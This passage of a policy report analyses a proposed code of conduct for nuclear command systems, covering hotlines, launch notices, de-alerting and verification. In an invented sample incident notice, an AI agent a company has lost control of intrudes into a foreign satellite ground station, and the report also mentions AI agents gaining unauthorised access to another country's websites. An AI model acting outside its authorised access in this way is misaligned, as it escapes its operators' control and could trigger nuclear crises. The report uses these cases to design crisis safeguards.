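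A voluntary text might be easier, and the United Nations has one for cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on 11 norms of responsible behaviour, and the General Assembly called on states to follow them. Under one norm, a state should not carry out cyber activity contrary to its legal obligations that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its use in serving the public. A command network does not serve the public in that sense, and the norms do not mention nuclear weapons. States could add a sentence naming NC3, but several of them have accused one another of breaking the existing norms.

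All these texts prohibit damage or interference, but none prohibits spying, so a code that banned all intrusion would have no precedent among them. This is strong evidence of what governments have been willing to sign.

### What states would have to give up

The first objection is that a ban on intrusion would remove a source of intelligence. States want to know how a rival's command system works, whether its alert level has changed and whether its leaders are preparing to fire. Such information can prevent a war. In the Taiwan scenario, American officials who could read Chinese messages might learn that the launchers had moved as a precaution. A government that thought its survival depended on this source would probably break the ban.

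A ban on disruption avoids most of this objection because it lets spying continue, but the victim still has to guess the spy's intentions. States could reduce this uncertainty without revealing any operation by keeping their spies out of the parts of a network that can change or send orders. A spy can learn which units are on alert without reaching the equipment that transmits launch messages. The victim could see from its own records which parts the spy had reached, so it could check this restraint more easily than a promise about intentions.

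States also want the option of disabling a rival's nuclear forces in a war. The wargame suggests how tempting that option is, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that a norm of restraint may be hard to reach. A military planner could argue that if nuclear war has become likely, blocking even some of the enemy's launch orders would save millions of lives.

That argument depends on the weapon working, which means blocking every route that carries launch orders. Suppose there are four routes and a cyberattack has a 90% chance of blocking each one. If the chances are independent, the attack blocks all four only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In about one case in three, an enemy who now believes that a nuclear strike has begun can still send the order. These numbers are invented, but the attacker cannot find the real ones by testing, because a test would reveal the weapon, so a leader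 would learn that it had failed only after the missiles were in the air.

Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more routes between command posts, so that attackers are less sure their cyber weapons will work. Such uncertainty made players in the wargame more careful, and a state can create it without a rival's agreement. Redesigning networks this way may achieve more than the rule would. It would also make the rule easier to accept, because a state gives up less by promising not to attack when the attack would probably fail.

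### Breaches and boundaries

Verification is a harder problem because outsiders cannot inspect a state's hacking tools, and a victim may never notice an intrusion or may keep quiet about it to protect its own methods. Schneider and colleagues point out that policymakers would have to restrain themselves with no real ability to check whether their adversaries were doing the same.

Even poor detection has some effect on a state that breaks the rule often. If a victim notices only one intrusion in five, a rival that attempts ten in a year has an 89% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), assuming the chances of discovery are independent. If all ten use the same method, the victim may miss them all, and the figure falls towards 20%. A careful state that breaks in once and waits would probably escape notice, and it is also the state most likely to be preparing for war.

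Proving who carried out an intrusion is even harder. A third country could imitate a Chinese or American operation, and after 2026 a government could claim, perhaps truthfully, that an AI agent had acted by itself. A code should therefore hold states responsible for stopping an intrusion and removing its effects, whoever or whatever began it, as the 1989 agreement did for interference. A state could then comply without admitting guilt, and a refusal to help would be informative. The rules for the incident hotline should set how quickly a state must tell the victim.

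Finally, hackers need to know which systems are off limits. Hospitals can display a red cross, but a state that published the addresses of its nuclear networks would be giving attackers a list of targets. The rule could instead protect functions, such as missile warning and the transmission of nuclear orders, and name only publicly known facilities, including large radars and warning satellites. An attacker who entered an unnamed network and found nuclear traffic would have to leave.

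States would be tempted to abuse this protection by claiming that every valuable satellite had a nuclear function. The United States could claim the same protection for conventional traffic in the Pacific as for its launch orders, and China could do the same for its conventional missiles. The code could discourage this with a bargain that combines Crawford's Rule 9 with Rules 11 and 12, under which only systems used solely for NC3 receive full protection. That would give states a reason to separate their networks. Separation would take years, however, and today's shared satellites would be exposed in the meantime, so the code would also need a temporary promise not to disrupt shared systems that carry missile warnings or nuclear orders. Military planners would resist that promise most strongly, because those satellites would be among their first targets in a conventional war.

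## Hotlines, incident notices and more time to decide

Once an officer's screen shows incoming missiles, a ban on hacking nuclear command systems no longer helps, but the government can still check whether another state has announced a launch, ask the other side what is happening, or wait for better evidence. The first two options depend on arrangements the governments have already made, and all three depend on how many minutes the leader has to decide.

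### The 1971 duty to report

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents on 30 September 1971. Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect "unidentified objects", or if it sees "signs of interference with" those systems or their communications. The duty applies when the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 2 requires a state to report any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create such a risk, and to try immediately to make its weapon harmless.

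Article 3 of the 1971 agreement is unusual because it requires a state to tell its rival when its own warning systems raise an alarm. If an American radar detects an unidentified object, Washington tells Moscow, which may be able to explain that the object is a falling rocket body. The drafters probably had jamming in mind when they wrote about interference, but the word also fits malicious code in a satellite ground station.

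The agreement was in force during the false alerts of 1979, 1980 and 1983, but it did not stop Brezhnev from complaining about the first. Part of the problem is that each government judges for itself whether an event could lead to war. American officers dismissed the 1979 alert in less than six minutes, so they could reasonably have decided they had nothing to report, even though ten fighters had already taken off. A code could remove this judgement by requiring states to give notice whenever they move forces because of an alarm, even if they already know the alarm was false.

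Governments also have a reason to stay silent about interference, because reporting a failed warning satellite may confirm to an attacker that the attack worked. A state can reveal less by reporting that part of its warning system has a fault, without naming the satellite, and that its forces are not preparing to fire.

France and Britain reached similar agreements with Moscow in 1976 and 1977, but Washington and Beijing have none.

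### Advance notice of launches

A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. For a submarine launch, the notice only has to name the quarter of the ocean, so it does not reveal where the submarine is.

Such a rule would have helped in March 1980, when a Soviet training launch set off one of the four American alerts that led to a threat assessment conference. At the time, the 1971 agreement required advance notice only of launches that would go beyond the launching country's territory toward the other country. The rule would not have helped in November 1979, June 1980 or September 1983, because no missile had flown.

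A notice also has to reach the right people. Norway's letter about its 1995 research rocket went to the Russian foreign ministry but, for reasons still unknown, never reached the defence ministry, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023). They think the letter would have reached the radar crews if Norway had sent it through the defence ministry's notification centre.

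| States | Arrangement in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 1988 agreement |
| China and Russia | 2009 agreement |
| India and Pakistan | 2005 agreement on ballistic missile tests |
| Britain and France | Voluntary notices under the Hague Code |
| United States and China | No agreement; China has announced some tests voluntarily |
| Israel and North Korea | No known agreement |

A US-China-Russia agreement would therefore add only the missing commitment between Washington and Beijing. ECFR suggests that it cover space launches as well as missiles. Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose that Moscow and Beijing first explain to the other recognised nuclear states the format of their own notices. Those states could then compare it with the American-Russian format and agree on a common one. China has so far notified Washington only voluntarily, so it can still withhold notice when relations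 are worst.

An attacker could also announce a test to disguise the first missile of an attack. Warning software should therefore label an announced launch but never remove it from the screen, and it should alert officers if the missile leaves its announced path. If the software removed announced launches, intruders could hide a real one by inserting a false notice.

### Hotlines and risk reduction centres

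During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Nikita Khrushchev and John F. Kennedy took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct link. It was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not the red telephone shown in films, and each side wrote in its own language. Written messages give translators and advisers an exact text to work from and keep a frightened leader from blurting something out. Engineers later added satellite links and fax.

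The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that aircraft leaving an American carrier were going to help the ship. Otherwise, Soviet officers who saw those aircraft take off could have thought the United States was joining the war.

The hotline is for leaders in an emergency, while the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, set up after the 1987 agreement, handle routine notices. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. American staff work around the clock, translate incoming messages at once and pass them to the relevant agencies. They test the line to Russia every two hours, with a person at each end.

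In 2022 the American centre exchanged about 5,000 messages with all its partners, 2,073 of them under New START. Two treaties on nuclear testing produced only eight messages in each direction, so most of the regular American-Russian traffic depended on New START, which expired in February 2026. ECFR reports that the two countries still carry out a range of Cold War risk-reduction measures. But their staff now handle far fewer real messages, and daily practice with ordinary messages makes an unusual one easier to recognise.

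The centres can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks, while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow about the change, adding "This is not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that nobody can prove such messages have prevented a war, but this one gave Russian officers an explanation for a higher alert level that might otherwise have looked like preparation for an attack.

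Governments have sent few notices about cyber incidents. Washington and Moscow began exchanging cyber notices in 2013, and the American centre also shares them with other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The centre logged 26 notices under the two arrangements from 2017 to 2022. One use was to share information about who was behind the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in widely used network software.

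Officials have sometimes chosen not to use the channels available to them during an incident. When India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile in March 2022, it did not use the hotline between senior Indian and Pakistani army commanders to warn Pakistan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

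Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a partial remedy, which is to send notices in an agreed format. Such notices are in effect authorised in advance, so nobody has to ask a minister before sending one. With a prepared form for an accidental launch, an Indian duty officer could have sent the missile's position and heading within a minute or two, and the government could have decided later how much blame to accept. The two researchers expect China to find this difficult because its government is not used to routine messages without constant oversight by senior officials.

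They would still like Britain, France and China to set up their own centres, starting with technical briefings and a five-way agreement on launch notices. This network would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

### CATALINK and Rule 10

Officials who want to talk may still lack a reliable way to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) reports that some secure hotlines are so outdated that senior leaders text each other on commercial messaging apps. The apps work well in peacetime, but an outage or an attack on the company that runs them could cut leaders off, and no government could restore service.

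The Institute for Security and Technology proposes CATALINK, a text-message hotline for all nuclear-armed states. Its 2026 paper, *The CATALINK Brief*, divides the system into three parts. A leader or official types a message on the Puck, a simple device used for nothing else. The Broker then chooses a route for the message. One possible route is the ROCCS, a permanently active mesh network that uses several radio frequencies and other channels. Each station can pass messages on to others, so the loss of one does not cut off the rest.

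Every state could read the designs and the code, then build its own devices from parts it trusts. China's leader, for example, would not have to use a device made in America. The designers want to keep the code short enough for users to know what each line does, and they plan to use mathematical proofs to show that the hardware and software behave as intended. Attackers could also search the open code for mistakes, but a short program has fewer of them. The proofs cannot confirm that the person holding the Puck is the one the recipient expects.

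CATALINK is meant to supplement existing hotlines. Most of those connect only two states, so CATALINK's advantage is greatest in a crisis among three or more. American officials watching a war between India and Pakistan could use it to ask both governments about the same missile and compare the answers.

The project has moved slowly. When the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* reported on a workshop about the idea in 2020, the next step was to build a prototype. By May 2026 the institute had published prototype code but was still working on the design and looking for governments to support it. The Swiss and German foreign ministries have promised support through 2027, but neither country has nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state is known to have adopted the system.

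Speed is another limit. The Puck is supposed to deliver a message "in minutes", and officials then have to read it, check the facts and reply. That could work during an intercontinental missile's 30-minute flight, but a missile fired between India and Pakistan might land before the reply arrived.

Under Rule 10 of Crawford's draft, all nuclear-armed states should set up an open-source, secure hotline "such as CATALINK" with one another. Her commentary calls it a backup in case NC3 fails. The wording allows other designs, which is sensible because nobody has put CATALINK into service. But a government could buy the equipment, leave it unused and still comply. The rule should also require states to test the hotline routinely, staff it at all hours and, as in the 1971 agreement, report unidentified objects and interference. The tests and staffing would cost little, and states could begin with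 the channels they already have.

### The American and Chinese channels in late 2026

Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the channel in one sentence, and the White House text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) is equally short. Neither statement defines an incident or names the office that will answer.

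In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the channel was still being built, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. He said it would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own AI models. The American proposal before the summit was broader. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, it could have included warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world and notice of any autonomous action that a rival might mistake for an attack. Notice of such actions matters most for nuclear risk, but nobody has confirmed that it is still part of the plan.

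Specialists disagree about which AI incidents should trigger contact between the US and China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo expects an AI agent's unauthorised access to the other country's websites to be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would have covered several of the 2026 incidents, while Chan's would probably have excluded those that companies described as having minimal impact. Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command.

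*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the newsletter logogram, would limit the channel to shared dangers such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control, leaving hostile acts that have been attributed to a state to be handled elsewhere. This would make the channel easier to keep open when relations are poor. But a victim often cannot tell at first whether someone ordered an intrusion, so a state should be able to ask about it through the channel before anyone has assigned blame.

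Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about. Triolo points out that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about the breach it had discovered in August, and a channel between governments would not have shortened that delay. Triolo suggests that technical staff at AI safety institutes or new regulators could run the channel. They would understand the software, but they would also need a direct line to the officers who watch for missiles.

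Those officers' superiors are holding separate talks. The American and Chinese militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The lead participants were Cynthia Karras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's international cooperation office, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon said they had recognised the importance of practical ways to communicate, but it announced no specific agreement.

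UA.News calls this the group's first meeting, but the Chinese defence ministry counts it as the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. The group met in 2020, and the Pentagon said afterwards that both delegations considered quick communication in a crisis important, as the South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* reported. Both sides agreed on this again six years later. In between, China suspended the military hotline in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and did not agree to restore it until November 2023.

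Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more hopeful. They cite the two militaries' long-running maritime safety talks as evidence that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some practical value in them. An AI incident channel could meet these conditions, especially if its staff exchange test messages every day.

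### A sample incident notice

In the following invented example, a company in country A loses control of an AI agent, which enters a satellite ground station in country B. A's duty officer sends this notice:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Notice 14, sent 02:41 UTC |
| Type of event | Unintended network intrusion by an AI agent |
| What happened | A company's research agent entered a ground station in B at about 02:10 |
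| Nuclear forces | A has launched no missiles and has not raised its alert level |
| Systems at risk | The station may relay missile-warning data |
| Confidence | Company records show the entry; A does not know whether the agent changed any data |
| Action taken | The company shut the agent down at 02:31 |
| What B can check | Traffic from the listed addresses should have ended at 02:31 |
| Request | Confirm any missile warning with sensors that do not use this station |
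| Next message | By 03:00, even if A has learned nothing new |
| Sender | Duty officer's name, telephone line and authentication code |

The confidence field helps keep B's officers from reporting a guess as fact when they pass the message up to their leader. The notice also promises a time for the next message, because the officers might mistake an unexplained silence for the start of an attack. A can send the notice without revealing how its own warning system works or sharing the agent's code.

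B may still not believe the notice. A state planning an attack could send the same notice to make B distrust a real warning. An intruder could also forge one, and AI-generated voices would make a confirming telephone call less reassuring. A's officers might be honest but misinformed, because the company had misread its records or another agency was running a secret operation.

The value of a message depends on whether an honest sender is more likely to send it than a dishonest one. In the earlier exercise, a satellite alarm during an intrusion had about a 33% chance of being real. Suppose the suspected country would send a timely denial in 80% of cases if it were innocent and in 40% if it were attacking. A denial would then lower the chance of a real attack to about 20%, and silence would raise it to about 60%. If an attacker were as likely to send a denial as an innocent country, the recipient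 would learn nothing from it.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate a danger in relying on a hotline. Officers who expect a reply may mistake a broken line for a sign of guilt. Frequent line tests reduce this danger, because officers who know that the link failed an hour ago will treat silence as weaker evidence. The sample notice gives the exact time the traffic should have stopped because facts that the recipient can check are more useful than assurances.

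### Waiting for the first explosion

These messages don't help a leader who must decide before a reply can arrive. The most direct way to gain time is to give up launch on warning and decide under attack instead. In the strictest form of this policy, the leader uses the missiles' flight time to consult, question the evidence and choose a response, but launches no weapon until a nuclear explosion confirms the attack.

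The main objection to waiting until warheads land before retaliating is that the first explosions may destroy the weapons a country would retaliate with, including the 400 American missiles in silos. An enemy might be more tempted to attack if it were confident that those missiles would stay in their silos until the first warhead landed. Russia relies more heavily on land-based missiles than the United States does, and a state with a small arsenal could lose nearly all its weapons.

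Supporters answer that silos are only part of the American force. Submarines carry more than half of the country's deployed strategic warheads, so an attacker who destroyed every silo would still face retaliation. An attacker also could not be sure that the United States would keep its promise not to launch on warning, since a leader who saw hundreds of missiles on radar could break it. That doubt preserves some deterrence but makes the promise alone a poor safeguard. Changes in plans and training would add more safety. If commanders no longer practise launching on warning, they are less likely to recommend it to a president facing a false alert.

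The attack might also kill the leader or cut communications before anyone could order a reply. To prepare for this, a leader could approve a response while the missiles are in flight, to take effect only if warheads land. Someone else would then have to confirm that they had landed, possibly with half the communications network destroyed. The alternative is to build communications and command posts that can survive the first strike. This is expensive, but it also helps against a cyberattack because orders can be sent by more than one route.

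### A delay of one to three days

Lowering alert levels would add physical steps between an order and a launch. A state can store warheads away from missiles, remove a part that each missile needs, or lock silo equipment so that crews have to visit every site before firing. These methods also protect against an accidental launch, because a false command alone could not launch an armed missile.

In 2012 a commission of the disarmament group Global Zero, led by the retired American general James Cartwright, proposed keeping forces at a readiness from which an offensive nuclear strike would take 24 to 72 hours to prepare. A delay built into the equipment is stronger than a promise to wait, which a leader can abandon in seconds. Both would remove the pressure to decide within minutes, but they would do more than is necessary to catch a false missile alert:

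| Delay | What people could learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Whether other sensors confirm the alarm | Too long for the shortest missile flights |
| 1 hour | Whether any warheads have landed | An attack could destroy silos before they fire |
| 24 hours | Whether an intruder altered the data, or who was behind a single explosion | The enemy could keep attacking weapons and command posts |
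| 72 hours | What allies and rival governments propose | Forces and communications must survive for three days |

An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, so an hour's wait would expose almost every false report of one. Longer delays would help after a cyberattack on NC3 or a single nuclear explosion of unknown origin, when investigators might need a day or more to learn who was responsible. They would also give an angry or exhausted leader time to reconsider and advisers time to object.

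Opponents fear that a 24-hour delay would give an enemy even more time to launch a second attack and hunt for weapons that had survived the first. Any nuclear state would therefore find it very hard to accept a delay that applied to every weapon. Supporters can reply that most of the safety gain comes from delaying the weapons most vulnerable to a first strike, since these create the pressure to fire early. Submarines could stay ready to retaliate, as long as their crews had orders to wait for confirmation of an attack.

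A race to restore readiness is harder to rule out. Suppose A's forces need 24 hours to return to alert and B's need 72. If A starts secretly and B notices and responds six hours later, A is ready 54 hours before B. If both need 24 hours, A's lead shrinks to six hours. During that lead, A might be tempted to strike, and B's leaders would know it. Even preparations that A meant as a precaution could push B to hurry or to attack A's forces by other means. Forces that are always on alert do not create this particular temptation, because neither side has to catch up.

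Equal preparation times would shorten the lead one state could gain over another, and preparations would be harder to start in secret if they required work that satellites can see, such as trucking warheads to silos. A code could also require states to give notice before returning any weapons to alert, stating the reason and the number of weapons. These measures help only if the state that finishes first gains little. A country with several submarines hidden at sea can tolerate being a day behind, because it could still retaliate after a strike on its unready missiles. Being a day behind would probably be too dangerous for a country without such submarines, so it might reject the delay.

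Governments have lowered alert levels without negotiating a treaty to do so. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 land-based missiles off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days by taking about 500 Soviet missiles off alert. Relations were improving, and the American missiles were already due for retirement, so this is weak evidence that rivals would do the same when relations are tense.

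In 2019, China and Pakistan stored or controlled their warheads separately in peacetime. If they still do, a rule to keep as many weapons in that condition as they do now would require less change from them than a stand-down would from the United States or Russia. For China, the rule would be most useful if it came soon, because the Pentagon believes that China is moving towards launch on warning.

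## Whether states would adopt a code and keep to it

A government could leave a code of conduct for nuclear command, control and communications as easily as it joined, but rivals have accepted similar rules before. The Hague Code of Conduct has covered ballistic missiles since 2002, and an American-Soviet agreement has covered encounters between warships since 1972.

### The Hague Code in practice

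Each year, a state that subscribes to the Hague Code declares its policy on ballistic missiles and space rockets and reports the number and general class of those it launched the year before. Before a launch, it notifies the other subscribers of the class of missile or rocket, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction. It may also invite foreign observers to its launch sites. The Code's text, reproduced in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Key documents about the HCoC*, requires subscribers to take every decision by consensus. Austria collects the declarations and notices and runs the restricted website where subscribers read them.

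The Code had 145 subscribers by August 2026, one more than Crawford counted in March. Five nuclear-armed states have subscribed, but China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not. Brockmann shows in *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles* that in 2023 every European country had subscribed, but only three of the 15 countries in the Middle East had.

States have joined the Code more consistently than they have complied with it. Russia began sending launch notices in 2004 but stopped on 1 January 2008. According to Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*, Russia complained that other subscribers had refused to make the reporting more optional and that some of them sent no notices. The United States had never sent one through the Code, although it told Russia about long-range missile tests under their 1988 agreement. It had promised to start when a joint US-Russian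 data centre opened, but the centre had not opened.

In May 2010 the United States told other subscribers to the Hague Code of Conduct that it would announce its civilian space launches and "the majority" of its long-range missile tests, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News. A diplomat expected Russia to resume its own notices. The American decision came a month after the American and Russian presidents signed New START, so better relations may be as good an explanation as Russian pressure. Russia had also complained that about half the subscribers filed no annual declaration, though most of those states had no missiles or space rockets. Outsiders cannot calculate today's compliance rate because the declarations and notices are confidential.

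Russia has stayed in the Code and kept attending its meetings during its war in Ukraine. But in June 2023 the subscribers could not agree on a public statement, and one of them, believed to be Russia, blocked even a summary by the chair. The war still dominated part of the May 2026 meeting. EEAS's *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026) condemns Russia, Iran and North Korea at length before it turns to the Code.

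The Code also does not cover cruise missiles or drones, as VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre, noted after a workshop with diplomats. India subscribes to the Code, but the BrahMos missile it accidentally fired into Pakistan was a cruise missile, so the Code would not have required India to give notice even of a planned test.

The Code also sets no deadline for notice and does not firmly define which missiles count, so a subscriber that gave only a few hours' notice would not clearly have broken it. A dispute in 2026 exposed this gap. In July, China test-fired a submarine missile that reportedly landed about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that China had told them beforehand, but the US State Department complained that the notice it received came only a few hours ahead and gave little detail. On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries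 called for at least 24 hours' notice, according to the same consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). China's ambassador called the statement political and said that his country's past notices did not oblige it to send more.

### The agreement on incidents at sea

American and Soviet crews spent much of the 1960s harassing each other with mock attacks, low passes and deliberate bumping. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes over the carrier USS *Essex*, killing everyone aboard. Washington proposed talks that year, and Moscow accepted in 1970. The naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to their keeping the discussion practical and away from politics.

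The two governments signed the agreement on 25 May 1972. Unlike the Hague Code, it is legally binding. It requires ships to stay clear of each other's formations and of carriers launching aircraft, and to use agreed signals. Crews may not simulate attacks, fire objects towards a passing ship or shine lights at its bridge. Both sides must also warn other ships and aircraft before doing anything dangerous on the high seas.

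Within two years of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, the number of incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Relations were improving in 1972, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. But Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer who opposes a similar agreement with China, partly credits the American-Soviet agreement.

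The navies also agreed to meet every year, which gave each side a place to raise complaints. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting, but a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The American delegation went to Moscow in May as planned, though it refused the usual lavish entertainment.

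US Navy secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". After the Soviets complained about how American aircraft approached Soviet bombers, the US Navy changed its procedures. Both sides could make such changes quietly because the people at the meetings ran the fleets.

The meetings could not prevent confrontations that a government wanted. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes how the Soviet navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery work after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped American ones in the Black Sea. American officers protested at the 2016 meeting about a new series of close encounters with Russian ships and aircraft, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy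 chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016). The two navies were still meeting in May 2021, nine months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The 1998 maritime agreement between China and the United States is a less encouraging example. It included many of the 1972 agreement's provisions and the same kind of annual meetings, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Three years later, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. The two governments disagreed about whether such planes and ships had the right to operate off China's coast, which rules on safe distances could not settle. A ban on hacking NC3 could run into the same problem if one side sees spying on command networks as normal and the other sees it as preparation for war.

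Pedrozo's other objection is that an agreement between navies does not bind the Chinese fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian patrol vessels that did much of the harassing. This objection applies even more directly to cyber operations, where an NC3 code that covered only armed forces would not bind contractors or AI companies.

### How far the comparison holds

Crawford argues that support for the Hague Code suggests a code on NC3 could win similar support, because the Hague Code deals with a related subject and five nuclear-armed states have endorsed it. She hopes that at least most nuclear-armed states would adopt a code on NC3.

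There is some precedent for states adopting such a code and keeping to it. Some nuclear-armed states have accepted the Hague Code of Conduct, a non-binding text on ballistic missiles, and Russia has kept attending its meetings alongside countries that arm Ukraine. Su and colleagues note that China joined another voluntary agreement, the 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, as did the United States, Russia and France.

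Most of the Hague Code's subscribers gave up nothing by joining, since they had no missile launches to announce. An NC3 code would mainly burden nine governments, and only five of them have joined the Hague Code in its 24 years. Breaches of the Hague Code are also easier to see than breaches of an NC3 code would be. When Russia stopped giving launch notices in 2008, the other subscribers knew at once, but they would not have noticed if it had dropped a two-person rule.

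Crawford's comparison therefore works for the parts of her code that resemble the Hague Code, such as the hotline and any duty to send notices. It gives little evidence of whether states would accept or follow rules on who makes the launch decision, how they test software, or what an AI program may do inside a command centre. The incidents-at-sea agreement may be a better model for those rules, because its annual meetings let officers discuss specific events that both sides had recorded.

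### Rule 15 and the monitoring body

Under Rule 15, states should create a body to monitor whether they follow the code. Crawford models this body on the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 states that coordinate export controls on missile technology. She describes it as a monitoring body for the Hague Code.

This is a mistake. The Hague Code grew out of discussions within the MTCR, but Brockmann explains that states created it as an independent instrument and gave it no way to verify what subscribers report. Austria receives the subscribers' papers and passes them on. The Code allows its annual meeting to set up a voluntary procedure for resolving questions about declarations, but this would not be monitoring, because the state being questioned could decline to take part. Elsewhere in the paper, Crawford describes the Code more accurately, as a system of meetings, information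 exchange and voluntary reports.

The error makes Rule 15 look easier to implement than it is. No existing body monitors anything like NC3, and the rule does not specify who would sit on the new body, what it could inspect or what it could do about a breach. Crawford also suggests that the MTCR's members sponsor the new code. They include the same five nuclear-armed states that subscribe to the Hague Code, so their sponsorship would not help bring in the other four.

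A more modest body could still be useful. A small secretariat could publish a list of the governments that had filed their declarations, completed a fail-safe review and answered the monthly hotline test. It would need authority to publish the list without anyone's consent, since one Hague Code subscriber was able to block even a summary. Officers from warning centres could meet every year, as the navies did, to discuss false alerts, late notices and suspected intrusions. Neither arrangement would prove that a state kept humans in control, but the list would at least show which states had not filed their declarations, completed a review or answered the hotline test.

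### What outsiders could check

Arms control inspectors have mostly counted large objects. A missile silo takes months to build and stays where it is, whereas an officer can change a setting in warning software in seconds, including an hour after the inspectors leave. States could still give each other some evidence:

| Method | What it could show | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Which functions a government says people control | Leave a program out or describe it vaguely |
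| Demonstrations | That a crew can stop a false alert or work without AI | Rehearse one procedure and use another on duty |
| One-way data links | That a program can read data but not send commands back | Add a second connection elsewhere |
| Visits | Where equipment stands and which steps need two people | Choose the sites, or change the settings afterwards |
| Shared test methods | How often a program makes errors on agreed cases | Test one version and install another |

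Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states publish declarations on how they are integrating AI, then work towards common standards for safety and performance. Declarations are the weakest evidence but the easiest to obtain, and they give a rival something specific to ask about. If a government declares that no AI program handles launch orders, a rival could ask it to explain a later advertisement for such a program.

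A one-way data link is hardware, often a light source facing a light detector, that lets data travel in only one direction. Engineers could use one to feed satellite data to an AI program without letting the program alter the satellite's records, and another to send status reports out of a launch centre without letting any command in. A visiting engineer could examine the device more easily than a million lines of code. However, examining it would not reveal a hidden radio link, and the device would not stop false data from travelling in the permitted direction.

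Visits are most likely to find violations when the visitors choose where to go. Suppose a state has ten command centres, two of which break the rules, and visitors inspect three at random. The chance that they find at least one violation is 1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8), or 53%. If the host chooses the three sites, the chance falls to almost zero. No nuclear state is likely to let a rival pick freely among its command centres, because the visit would also show the rival what to attack.

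Shared tests could protect more secrets. The owner of a warning program would first give its rival a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the software and changes if anyone alters the program. Both sides would then draw the test cases at random, so the owner could not tune the program to them in advance. The owner would run the test in front of observers who saw only the number of errors. Checking the fingerprint again would confirm that nobody had swapped the program during the test, but not that the same program ran in the real warning centre. Even an error count might help an attacker decide whether to try deceiving the program.

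None of these methods can show whether a second official judges the evidence independently or just agrees with the leader. Outsiders could find out only by watching a real decision, and by then the information would be of little use.

### Promises that nobody can verify

An unverified promise can make a state less safe if the state relies on it. Suppose state A believes state B's promise not to enter A's warning network, and so searches less for intruders. If B breaks the promise, A is worse off than if B had never made it. Saltini and Pan criticize pledges of human control for the same reason. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put those pledges into practice.

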